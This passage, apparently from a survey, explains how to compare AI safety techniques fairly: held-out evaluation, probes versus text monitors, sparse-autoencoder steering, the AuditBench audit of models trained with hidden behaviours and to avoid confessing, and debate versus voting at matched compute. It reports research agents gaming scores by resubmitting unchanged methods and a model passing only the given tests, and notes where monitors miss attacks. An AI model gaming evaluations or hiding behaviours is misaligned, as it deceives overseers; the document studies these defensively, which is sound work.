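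Chen and colleagues also used each test for a separate purpose. The agents saw scores from three to five benchmarks per problem. The researchers hid another benchmark from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and did not use those results to choose anything. The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every problem and conversation length. In a separate experiment, agents that saw scores from only one benchmark found methods that did not generalise.

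The researchers still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one of these reached the top three for its problem. Such errors could matter a great deal if people rely on automated research to decide whether a model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that people could then trust a dangerous model even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

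### Rules for testing a technique without labels

Experimenters should set aside whole tasks before they start developing a technique. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks. New questions from the same task aren't enough, because in the first automated research project, shortcuts that worked on the original mathematics and coding questions also worked on the harder ones meant to test generalisation.

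The held-out tasks should resemble the intended use. If the company will train its monitor on English conversations and use it on Spanish ones, it should test the English-trained monitor on Spanish conversations. Le and colleagues trained a student on one dataset about harmless responses and tested it on another, without using any examples from the second for training or tuning. The student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the first dataset but only 0.52 on the second.

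Experimenters should fix the method, its settings and its selection rule before they see any score on the held-out tasks. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in writing before training, and the agent could not change the description afterwards. If a technique needs new settings for each task, experimenters should choose them by the procedure that a user without labels would follow.

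Every score that a developer sees should count as access to the labels. Each technique's developers, whether human or AI, should get the same number of scored submissions, and the report should state that number. Accepting models instead of predictions prevents the simplest way of recovering labels, and rounding the scores makes other ways harder. Experimenters can retrain each finalist several times with new random seeds and average the scores to remove lucky results. These measures don't make a repeatedly used test set reliable again, so the final score should come from an unused test set.

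Experimenters should report two scores for any technique that is supposed to work without labels, one with settings chosen without labels and one with settings chosen using labels (oracle selection), and call the second an upper limit. Suppose the company's unsupervised probe scores 85% when engineers use labels to choose its layer and orientation, but 80% when they don't. If the prompted text monitor scores 82%, the probe beats it only when engineers use labels.

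The company might label a few conversations just to choose the probe's orientation. That could be worth an hour's work, but the probe would no longer be unsupervised. Musgrave and colleagues point out that anyone with a few target labels should also use them for training. To keep access equal, the engineers should also let the text monitor use the labeled conversations, for example by putting them in its prompt.

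## Comparing techniques that read a model's internals with those that read its text

Disputes about whether access to a model's internals is useful often depend on which technique was given labeled data. One such dispute is about *steering*, in which researchers change a model's activations while it writes. They usually add a direction that represents a concept, such as baseball, to make the model write about it. The steering strength is how much of the direction they add. A low strength may have no effect, while a high one makes the model worse at following instructions.

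A *sparse autoencoder* provides thousands of such directions at once. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Training needs no labels, but the features have no names. To name one, researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate the feature and ask what the texts have in common.

### How sparse autoencoders lost to prompting

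In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler techniques on two small Gemma 2 models. They tested two layers of each model with 500 concepts per layer, taken from the existing names of the autoencoders' features. For each concept they had 144 machine-written training examples, half of which contained the concept.

In the detection task, a technique had to identify passages that contained the concept. In the steering task, it had to make the model include the concept in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

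| Technique | What it used for each concept | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The name | 92.9% | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | Examples with the concept | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Examples with the concept | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | Labelled examples | 94.2% | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 94.0% | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Labelled examples | 91.4% | – |
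| Sparse autoencoder, named feature | The name | 69.5% | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | Labelled examples | 91.7% | 0.157 |

LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods that train a small number of extra parameters. *Difference in means* finds a direction for a concept by subtracting the average activations on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it.

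Training labels account for about nine-tenths of the gap between the sparse autoencoders and the linear probe at detection. The named features trailed the probe by 24.5 points, but features chosen with the training labels trailed it by only 2.3. The detection task is also a weak test of the value of internals, because a classifier that only counted words reached 91.4%.

Labels did not help the sparse autoencoders with steering, and prompting performed best by a wide margin without any labelled examples. Wu and colleagues concede that the features' names are partly responsible, since they often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. A feature with the wrong name may steer the model strongly towards something else and still score zero.

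### What the reply changed

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the machine-written names with the topic tags that users give their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag but not in other posts. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. On several forums, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

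| | *AxBench* | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the names | A language model's descriptions | Users' tags |
| Concepts tested | A sample of 500 per layer | The 50 best matches |
| Layers of the larger model | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Ones with published names | Ones that use fewer features at a time |
| Steering method | Add the feature's direction | Hold the feature at a fixed value |
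| Strengths tried | 14 | 20 |
| Instructions used to choose a strength | 5 | 15 |

Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, and they say that *AxBench* used one strength for all features. But in *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength separately for each concept. If so, the two papers' methods of choosing strengths differed only in how many strengths they tried and how much data they used.

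The new labels made access more equal, since LoRA had already learned from labelled examples. Choosing the best matches was less fair, because a user who wants to steer a model towards a particular concept can't swap that concept for one that has a good feature. The average over the 50 selected pairs is therefore not directly comparable with an average over 500 sampled concepts. The selection also explains some of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected features their old machine-written names, those features still steered better than random ones.

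The comparison with LoRA has another problem, because Jørgensen and Hansen copied its score from *AxBench* and did not train LoRA on the new tags. They reran prompting and the original sparse-autoencoder baseline on 100 random features with the old names, and the results largely agreed with the published ones. Prompting did better on the new tags than on the old names, possibly because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too.

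LoRA was also a weak baseline. On the larger model in *AxBench*, it scored 0.602 and 0.580 at the two layers, while LoReFT scored 0.777 and 0.764. Sparse autoencoders that match LoRA are therefore still well behind the best fine-tuning result.

The reply is good evidence that *AxBench* understated what well-chosen features can do. Jørgensen and Hansen, who describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, developed their method on one layer and seven forums, then tested it on another layer and four more forums. Their features did nearly as well as prompting at including the concept, so most of the remaining gap in the overall score must come from fluency and following instructions.

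It does not show that sparse autoencoders beat fine-tuning when both have the same labels. To test that, researchers could train LoRA, LoReFT and difference in means on the same tagged posts and score every technique on the same tags. Difference in means is an especially useful control because it also finds a direction from labelled posts, so if it steers just as well, the sparse autoencoder adds nothing.

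### Concepts that nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such comparisons mostly test sparse autoencoders on the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, the user already knows the concept and can collect examples of it or name it in a prompt. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when the user is trying to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. Nobody can label examples of a concept before thinking of it, so a baseline that needs labelled examples is impossible there.

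Classifiers that read sparse autoencoder features should be expected to do worse at detection than those that read the activations directly. The features are an imperfect summary of the activations, or a "garbled" version in Blackwell's terms, so the best classifier that reads the features can't beat the best one that reads the activations.

This argument rules out labelled baselines for discovery, but not all baselines. A language model could read the same headlines and suggest concepts that might predict clicks. Researchers could let each technique propose the same number of concepts and then test them all on new headlines. Peng and colleagues are right that a technique's loss at steering is little evidence of how it would do in this comparison, but the claim that it would win also needs evidence.

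### Auditing models for unknown behaviours

*AuditBench* tests discovery, because its investigator agent does not know which behaviour to look for. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that describe it. They then used a weaker or a stronger kind of training to stop the models from confessing, which produced 56 models.

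The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. The March 2026 announcement of *AuditBench* gave the agent's success rate as about 37% with ordinary chat, slightly above the paper's 35.5%, and over 50% with the best black-box tools.

The three best tools all avoid the usual chat format. They let the agent write the start of the model's answer, have the model write a user's message, or have it continue plain text. Many commercial services do not offer all of these options, so even these black-box tools may need more access than a customer has.

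Each of the three also came with an auxiliary model, which wrote up to 100 test inputs at a time. The agent could write up to 25,000 tokens per run, but the tools' outputs did not count toward that limit. The winning tools therefore had more compute as well as different access.

Without the auxiliary model, the three formats did no better than chat. The auxiliary model might have helped just as much with ordinary chat, but none of the 13 sets of tools included that combination. The closest set gave the agent summaries of 50 long conversations from Petri, the conversation simulator, and the agent's success rate fell to 30.9%. This is weak evidence against the value of extra chat, because Petri's default scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of the hidden behaviours involve.

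Most of the white-box tools were also less flexible. Three of them returned a fixed analysis of 50 general prompts: a tool that listed sparse-autoencoder features, the *logit lens* (which translates a middle layer's activations into predicted words), and an *activation oracle* (a model trained to describe activations in plain language). The best black-box tools could generate new inputs in response to a hint from the agent. A fairer test would let the agent choose which inputs the white-box tools analyse.

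Access to internals helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The five white-box tools averaged 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat. The agent identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with sparse-autoencoder features and 14 with the activation oracle. But two of the best black-box tools succeeded in 15 runs, so the evidence was also available without internals. The researchers had used this model while developing their tools, which may have raised every tool's score.

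The advantage of reading internals disappeared on other models. On those trained more strongly against confessing, the white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat on average. The black-box tools' results also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Continuing plain text worked in 86.6% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these artificial models best resembles one that develops a hidden behaviour by accident, so the overall ranking of tools may not hold for real audits.

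### When an agent wastes good evidence

*AuditBench* also measured whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, without involving the investigator agent. Tools that did well on this test did not always help the agent, a difference the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

In some runs the agent barely used its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text but had no auxiliary model, it never did so. In other runs it used a tool but misread the result. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

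Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models now available. A stronger agent might recognise the clue about programming contests and might need less help from the auxiliary model. Experimenters who compare auditing tools should report both the result of the evidence test and the agent's success rate. If a tool passes the evidence test but the agent still fails, the cause may be the agent or the way the evidence was presented.

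### Probes and text monitors with the same labels

Techniques that monitor for a known problem are easier to compare fairly, because those that read internals and those that read text can learn from the same labels. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training set of about 8,000 conversations and labelled the evaluation data, which came from six other collections.

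A probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached an average AUROC of 91.6%, compared with 92.9% for the same model used as a prompted text monitor. Another table in the paper lists 97.0% for the prompted monitor, which would widen the gap from 1.3 to 5.4 percentage points. The prompted monitor also benefited somewhat from labels, because the researchers used labelled development data to choose among four prompts.

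When the researchers fine-tuned text monitors on the probe's synthetic conversations, one with 8 billion parameters tended to do slightly better than the probe, while one with 12 billion did worse. They suspect they did not tune the larger one well enough. They could not fine-tune a text monitor with 70 billion parameters, so the experiment does not compare the two approaches on the same model.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter, not as the only monitor. The main advantage of probes is that they need less compute. The researchers calculate that the probe needs about a millionth of the compute of a text monitor with 8 billion parameters, if the chatbot has already produced the activations.

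A classifier based on word statistics did far worse than the probe in this study. That makes the result more informative than the detection results in *AxBench*, where counting words was almost enough.

### Newer comparisons

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compared probes with prompted text monitors at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The main probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained each probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error, which reduced test error by an average of 0.8 points. They tried nine prompts for the text monitor but did not fine-tune it, so the probe had both more tuning and labels for training.

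The two monitors made very different mistakes. When another model disguised attacks as stories, the probe missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%. On known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. An overall ranking would depend heavily on which attacks the test included.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, asks what activations can add when a text monitor sees everything that the model sees. Let O be the full visible input, A the activations and Y the outcome that the monitor must predict. A fixed model computes its activations from its input, so A = f(O), and

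I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the information that A provides about Y once O is known. Any rule that uses the activations can be rewritten as a rule that first computes f from the input. The activations therefore contain no information that the full input lacks, so the best possible text monitor is at least as good as the best possible probe.

Real text monitors may fall short of this ideal for two reasons. They may not get the full input, as in the opening case, where the agent's system prompt was missing. They also don't have access to f, which depends on the model's weights. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain phrase. A text monitor can receive the phrase without any information that it triggers misbehavior, while a probe may detect the model's internal response to it. In Xu's terms, the text monitor lacks knowledge, which labelled examples of the phrase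 could supply.

Gao then compared a text-based monitor, a probe and a combination of both in four settings, training all three on the same labelled cases in each setting. The table shows the share of problem cases each method caught with thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%.

| Task | Text-based | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes inputs | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
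| Predicting a refusal | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Predicting whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

Activations clearly helped with the first two tasks, but the text-based monitor for high-stakes inputs used only the words themselves. A fine-tuned language model might have reduced the probe's lead if it had been used instead. For refusals, the text-based monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Some requests in that test had also appeared in training, but the probe still led by about 8 points on the 762 that had not.

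The third task had only 38 positive cases, so 5.3% is two cases. A second probe had an AUROC of 92% on individual attempts at this task but caught none of the 38 cases at its threshold. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and this probe did poorly at the strict threshold an operator would need. The fourth setting had only 23 harmless cases for choosing a threshold. Gao calculates that at least 59 are needed to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence, so none of the monitors could be used at that rate.

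### The cost of getting a probe's labels

A company that replaces its chatbot's model can usually keep its text monitor, but it may need new labelled activations for its probe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried to remove the need for these new activations. They describe each example by how far its activations are from those of several hundred reference examples. Two models can process the same references, so a probe trained on these distances in one model can also work in another.

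On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' AUROC above chance, without any labels from the new model. Some transfers went badly, such as on one set of questions about common misconceptions, where average AUROC fell from 89.1% to 72.5%.

Bakker and Louizos took the labels for their safety tests from Llama Guard 3, which is itself a text monitor. A probe trained on these labels can be a copy of the text monitor that takes less compute to run, but agreement with the labels can't show that the probe detects anything the text monitor misses. Testing that would require labels from another source, such as people who examined what the model did.

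Probes may also need fewer labels than most experiments use. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports promising results with very few examples of the problem, as long as there are many harmless ones. One of its tasks was spam detection, which is easy for current language models, so subtler problems may require more examples.

### Controls for claims about internals

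Anyone who claims that reading a model's internals helped should give both sides the same labels, as in the invented company's experiment. Ideally, experimenters would fine-tune the same model whose activations the probe reads. They should also give both sides any labels used to choose a prompt, layer, feature or steering strength.

The labels also need to be equally detailed for both techniques. Alfano and colleagues list recent probes from research at four companies. Some were trained with a label for each turn of a conversation, one with a label for the whole record, and one with a label for each chunk. A probe trained on labels that show which chunk was harmful has more information than a text monitor trained on labels that show only that harm occurred somewhere in the conversation.

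Both kinds of technique should also be tested on the same examples. The reply to *AxBench* instead compared steering on new tags with a LoRA score from old concepts. Experimenters who lack the resources to rerun a technique can still mention its published score but should leave it out of the ranking.

Finally, each white-box tool needs a text-only version that does the same job with the same help. The table suggests some.

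| White-box tool | Text-only version |
|---|---|
| Probe | The monitored model, fine-tuned as a text monitor on the same labels |
| List of sparse-autoencoder features | A language model's list of themes in the model's answers to the same prompts |
| Activation oracle | A language model's description of those answers |
| Steering towards honesty | A second answer from the model after an instruction to be honest |
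| Steering towards a concept | A prompt that names the concept, and fine-tuning on the same examples |

The text-only version of a technique should get the same number of prompts and the same auxiliary models. For example, an auditor who tests a feature list from 50 prompts could have a language model summarise the answers to those 50 prompts and give the investigator a list of the same length. If the investigator does equally well with both lists, the audit did not need the model's internals.

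Experimenters can also check a probe by having a different model read the same transcripts and training a second probe on that model's activations. If the second probe does as well as the first, the useful signal is probably in the text, and the first probe is mainly a low-compute way of reading it. If the first probe does much better, it may be detecting something specific to the monitored model. Before drawing that conclusion, experimenters should check that the second model is equally capable and received the same system prompt and reasoning.

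## Matching the compute that each technique uses

Extra compute can make a technique's design look better than it is, as it may have done for the prompt-generating tools in *AuditBench*. *Multi-agent debate* is a well-studied case. Several copies of a language model (the agents) answer a question separately, read one another's answers and answer again. After two or three rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Oversight researchers also use "debate" to mean an argument presented to a weaker judge, but here the agents decide the answer themselves.

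Three agents that debate for three rounds call the model nine times, so they might beat a single answer just by making more attempts. The natural control is *majority voting*, which samples several answers to the same question independently and takes the most common one.

### Nine debated answers and nine separate ones

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran both techniques on 23 open-weight models, with 100 questions per task. The table gives average accuracy on the three tasks where the models had clear room to improve.

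| Task | Single answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points. It tied with a vote among nine answers on the first two tasks and lost to it by 2.3 points on the third. Debate also took 1.6 times as long as voting and used 3.4 times as many tokens.

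Debate did not beat voting, which used the same number of calls, produced about as much text and processed far less input. This is strong evidence against debate on these tasks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a rule for such cases. To show that discussion helps, it has to beat a control that uses at least as much compute, but a control that does equally well with no more compute is enough to show that it doesn't help. If debate had won here, its extra tokens could have been the reason.

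*PACE* also reanalyses an experiment in which the control was a vote among the five agents' first answers, taken before any discussion, so it used less compute than the debate. A single answer averaged 67.0%, the vote 74.7% and the full debate 71.5%. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a repeated-sampling control. In 53 of them, the system did no better than that control.

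*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared elaborate prompting techniques to majority voting at equal compute budgets. Voting usually matched or beat them. In debates among six agents, the first six answers were equivalent to six independent samples, so debate and voting scored the same up to that point. Later rounds of debate improved the score less than further independent samples did, and the agents' answers became less varied.

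### What the agents gain from reading one another

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested whether the content of the discussion between agents matters. Teams of ten agents, all copies of the same small model, answered hard questions over three rounds and then voted. In one control, the agents revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's. In another, the noise control, they read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, which made the prompt longer.

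On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.6% with a single answer, 58.8% with debate, 61.0% when agents only corrected themselves, and 63.2% with noise. Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six combinations of model and test, although the two differences for Llama 3.1 could be due to chance. Debate used two to three and a half times as many tokens as self-correction, and nearly all the extra tokens were ones the agents read. For Qwen on mathematics, the debating agents wrote about as much as the self-correcting ones but read five times as much.

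The agents saw at most 140 tokens of each colleague's reasoning, so a fuller exchange might have done better. Single answers to mathematics problems had a limit of 350 tokens, so part of the gain from revising may have come from having a chance to finish.

A simple model in *PACE* shows when discussion improves the agents' answers at all. Let p be the share of agents who are right, a the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. One round then changes accuracy by

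(1 − p)a − pb

Debate raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy p is below a / (a + b), where a is the rate at which agents correct wrong answers and b is the rate at which they abandon right ones. In the mathematics debates, Qwen's agents corrected 18.8% of wrong answers and abandoned 6.9% of right ones, which gives a threshold of 73%, far above their starting accuracy of 25.6%. Ministral's agents corrected 10.7% and abandoned 70%, which gives a threshold of 13%, and their accuracy fell from 24.7% to 20.7%. These rates come from the debates themselves, so the model describes the results but did not predict them.

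### Equal calls are not equal compute

Suppose three agents debate for three rounds. The question is 200 tokens long, each answer is 300 tokens, and every agent rereads the full transcript in each round.

| Round | Each agent reads | Each agent writes | Total for three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 300 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 300 | 6,900 |

The debate uses 12,600 tokens. Nine separate samples use 9 × 500 = 4,500, and the debate's budget would buy about 25 samples. *PACE* gives the general formula for K agents and T rounds, where r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes, here 0.6:

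Equivalent samples = KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r

The first term counts the calls and the second counts the rereading, which grows much faster. Five agents debating for five rounds make 25 calls but use as many tokens as 175 samples. If each of the three agents reads only the latest answers from the other two, the debate uses about as much compute as 16 samples instead of 25.

The size of a fair control therefore depends on the unit. The money rows below use the price of reading one token as the unit, assuming that writing a token costs five times as much.

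| Unit | Debate | Nine samples | Samples the debate's budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tokens written | 2,700 | 2,700 | 9 |
| All tokens | 12,600 | 4,500 | about 25 |
| Money | 23,400 | 15,300 | about 14 |
| Money, with caching | 16,290 | 13,860 | about 11 |

With *caching*, a provider stores its work on text it has already processed and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. The last row assumes a 90% discount and a transcript that every agent reads in the same order. The discount disappears if each agent's prompt opens with a different instruction, such as a personality to adopt. Caching also makes votes cheaper, because every sample starts with the same question. A report should list cached and uncached tokens separately so that readers who pay different prices can recalculate the cost.

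For a single model, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly proportional to the total number of input and output tokens, since each one passes through the network. Counting operations is more useful when techniques use models of different sizes, because each token takes far more operations in a large model than in a small one.

Delay is a separate measure because it depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. A model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, and the rounds of a debate have to happen in order. With enough hardware, nine samples can be generated in the same time as one, while the debate takes at least three times as long.

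Operators should measure compute by what limits them. This may be delay for a monitor that must approve an action before an agent takes it, and is probably money for one that reviews the previous day's conversations overnight.

### When a shared limit is unfair

Two techniques with the same token limit can use different numbers of tokens. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, let each technique write up to 960 tokens per question. On questions that require combining several facts, debates typically wrote 422 to 518 tokens, while votes among three answers wrote only 26 to 117. Debate came first in one of the four combinations of model and test, by 3.4 points, and it had written far more than voting there. However, the limit on each response was tighter for debate, at 192 tokens per agent per turn compared with 320 for each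 voted answer. That may partly explain why debate scored 60.7% with Llama on school mathematics, while voting scored 83.3%.

Limits can also distort a comparison without anyone noticing. In the study of 23 models, some debate transcripts exceeded the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. The agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Debate initially trailed voting by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 when the researchers reran the affected debates with a larger window.

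Another mistake favoured debate. The software limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of 40,960, and debate led voting by 3.2 points on very hard science questions. Separate samples ran out of tokens mid-solution, while debating agents could build on one another's answers and finish sooner. With the full 40,960 tokens, voting led by 0.6 points, which is within the noise. Experimenters should record how many tokens each technique actually used and how many of its answers were empty or cut off.

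### Results in which debate keeps an advantage

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better results for multi-agent systems. On 1,000 difficult questions with Llama 3.1 70B, the best scores within about 20 times the compute of a single answer were 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for *mixture-of-agents*, in which copies of the model combine one another's answers in successive layers.

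They measured compute as estimated running time, and reading a transcript takes little time compared with writing. This measure is reasonable for someone who owns the hardware, but debate would have looked worse if they had counted all tokens. They also picked each technique's best setting using the test questions. Debate and mixture-of-agents have two settings to vary and voting has only one, so voting probably benefited least from luck. In the study of 23 models, voting led debate by 2.0 points on questions from the same benchmark.

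Other positive results are harder to attribute to discussion. In *MADIAVE* (2025), which extracts unstated details about products, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7% with ten calls each, but matching the number of calls favours debate, as the token calculation shows. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng found that teams of different models clearly gained from debating in one of 20 combinations of team type and task. The gain was 2.8 points, and one such result in 20 could easily be due to chance.

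*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) matched tokens more closely. When predicting diagnoses from clinical notes, several kinds of structured panel used 17,000 to 20,000 tokens per note and clearly beat repeated sampling from one prompt, which used about 19,000. But the panels also varied the prompts. A majority vote that used 6,300 tokens scored 85.8 out of 100, compared with 87.5 for the best panel, which used 15,500, so most of the panels' performance did not need a long discussion.

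Debate is much more likely to beat voting when the agents have different information. If they all have the same information, their messages can't add any, just as the activations a probe reads add none to the model's full input. Discussion might still help a model use the information it has, though theorists disagree about how often. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes one mathematical model in which debate can beat voting and another in which debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged.

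In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents only some of the facts needed for a decision, and the facts they all shared pointed to a wrong answer. Two rounds of debate reached 68.8% accuracy, which was better than voting. When agents passed on their facts instead of their opinions, accuracy reached 95.9%. The researchers then ran as many separate agents as they could with the same number of written tokens. At least one of these agents was right only about 65% of the time, so no method of choosing among their answers could have matched the group.

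The group's large advantage over separate agents was measured at equal compute but unequal access to information, because the separate agents never saw one another's facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94.2%. Nearly all of the group's lead therefore came from its access to more information, and an operator who can put every fact into one prompt may not need a group, though sometimes that is impossible. In another test, the answer was spread over more documents than any one agent could read, and a team that divided the reading scored 93.0%.

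Even useful messages take up context that an agent could use for thinking. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) studied agents whose reading and writing share one context window. Suppose an agent with unlimited room would be right 80% of the time. If it uses the whole window for thinking, it reaches 95% of that accuracy, or 76%. If it first reads its colleagues' answers, it has room to reach only 85% of its best possible accuracy. Debate can then beat thinking alone only if reading raises that best possible accuracy by more than 9.4 points, because (80 + 9.4) × 0.85 ≈ 76. The researchers measured the effect of reading and found that it was small and sometimes negative.

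Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of their 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. The gap was largest in small windows and almost vanished in large ones. Their models had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and most other results here also come from small or fairly old models. Current frontier models might therefore gain more from discussion.

### Training cost and cost per use

Some techniques need a lot of compute once and very little afterwards. The total cost of using a technique n times is F + cn, where F is the one-off cost and c is the cost of each use. Suppose the invented company's probe costs $5,000 for data labelling and training, then $0.01 per thousand conversations, while its prompted text monitor costs $500 to set up and $1 per thousand. The probe becomes cheaper after about 4.5 million conversations. If the company replaces its chatbot every three months and has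 to retrain the probe each time, it needs about that many conversations every three months for the probe to be cheaper.

The one-off compute should include every configuration the engineers tried, not just the one they kept. Studies often leave out this one-off compute. In one study, He and colleagues trained groups of agents on their own successful work, and one round of training cut a group's running compute from that of 9.6 separate agents to that of 6.4 with no loss of accuracy. They counted only the tokens that agents write in use, so these figures exclude the training and everything the agents read.

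### Plotting score against budget

A comparison at one compute budget can be misleading, so experimenters should plot each technique's score at several. They choose a unit of compute and a range of budgets that would be practical for users. They then run each technique at different sizes, such as votes of 1, 3, 9 and 25 samples and debates with different numbers of agents and rounds. They plot each score against the average compute the technique used, rather than the maximum it was allowed.

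The curve for voting takes little compute to produce, because experimenters can collect 50 answers to each question once, then repeatedly draw smaller groups from them to estimate how a vote of any smaller size would score. For debate, they should use separate validation questions to choose the best combination of agents and rounds at each budget.

If one curve is higher at every budget in the range, that technique is better for all of those users. If the curves cross, the better technique depends on the budget. Wang and colleagues found an example with *tree-of-thoughts*, a technique in which a model explores several partial solutions and drops the ones it rates as unpromising. On a number puzzle with GPT-4, voting stopped improving early and tree-of-thoughts beat it by a wide margin, but only with a large budget. With the weaker GPT-3.5, voting was better.

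Where curves cross, a report should state which technique is better on each side and give a range for the crossing point, since a small error in either score can move it a long way. Changing the unit moves the two curves sideways by different amounts, so techniques that cross when plotted against money may not cross when plotted against delay. The mix of questions also affects the comparison. In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, using 15 to 20 times the compute of a single answer added 9.0 points on hard questions but only 2.2 on easy ones.

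For tasks where a computer can check each answer, a simpler measure is sometimes enough. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, consider a technique that succeeds with probability p at a cost of c dollars per attempt. With a large budget and independent attempts, the best technique to repeat is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

Techniques with different costs can be compared by dividing −ln(1 − p) by the cost of an attempt in dollars, where p is the success rate. A technique that succeeds 20% of the time for $0.10 scores 2.2, and one that succeeds 60% of the time for $0.50 scores 1.8. The first technique scores higher because $0.50 buys five attempts with it, and if the attempts are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds.

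Dong and Shigida tested repeated attempts on programming-contest problems with a budget of up to $2 each. Separate attempts solved more problems than an agent that could run and debug its code, even though the agent's costs included caching discounts. But the contest's official checker picked out any correct program from up to 50 separate attempts, while the agent got one run or three shorter ones. The separate attempts therefore had more chances to be scored. Without such a checker, someone would have to choose among the programs, and the advantage could shrink or disappear.

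## Comparing oversight protocols that tell the judge different things

When no program can check an AI system's answer, a judge who knows less than the system may have to do it. An *oversight protocol* is a procedure for helping that judge. Researchers usually test protocols on questions with two possible answers and count how often the judge picks the right one.

An *unaided judge* sees only the question and the two answers. In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for one of the answers, and the judge can usually question it before deciding. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and the judge decides between them.

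To imitate an AI system that knows more than its judge, experimenters often hide something from the judge, such as a text or a calculator. This makes the unaided judge a poor baseline. A judge who hears quotes from a hidden text has more information than one who hears nothing, and might do better even if the arguments around the quotes were useless.

### Questions about a story the judge cannot read

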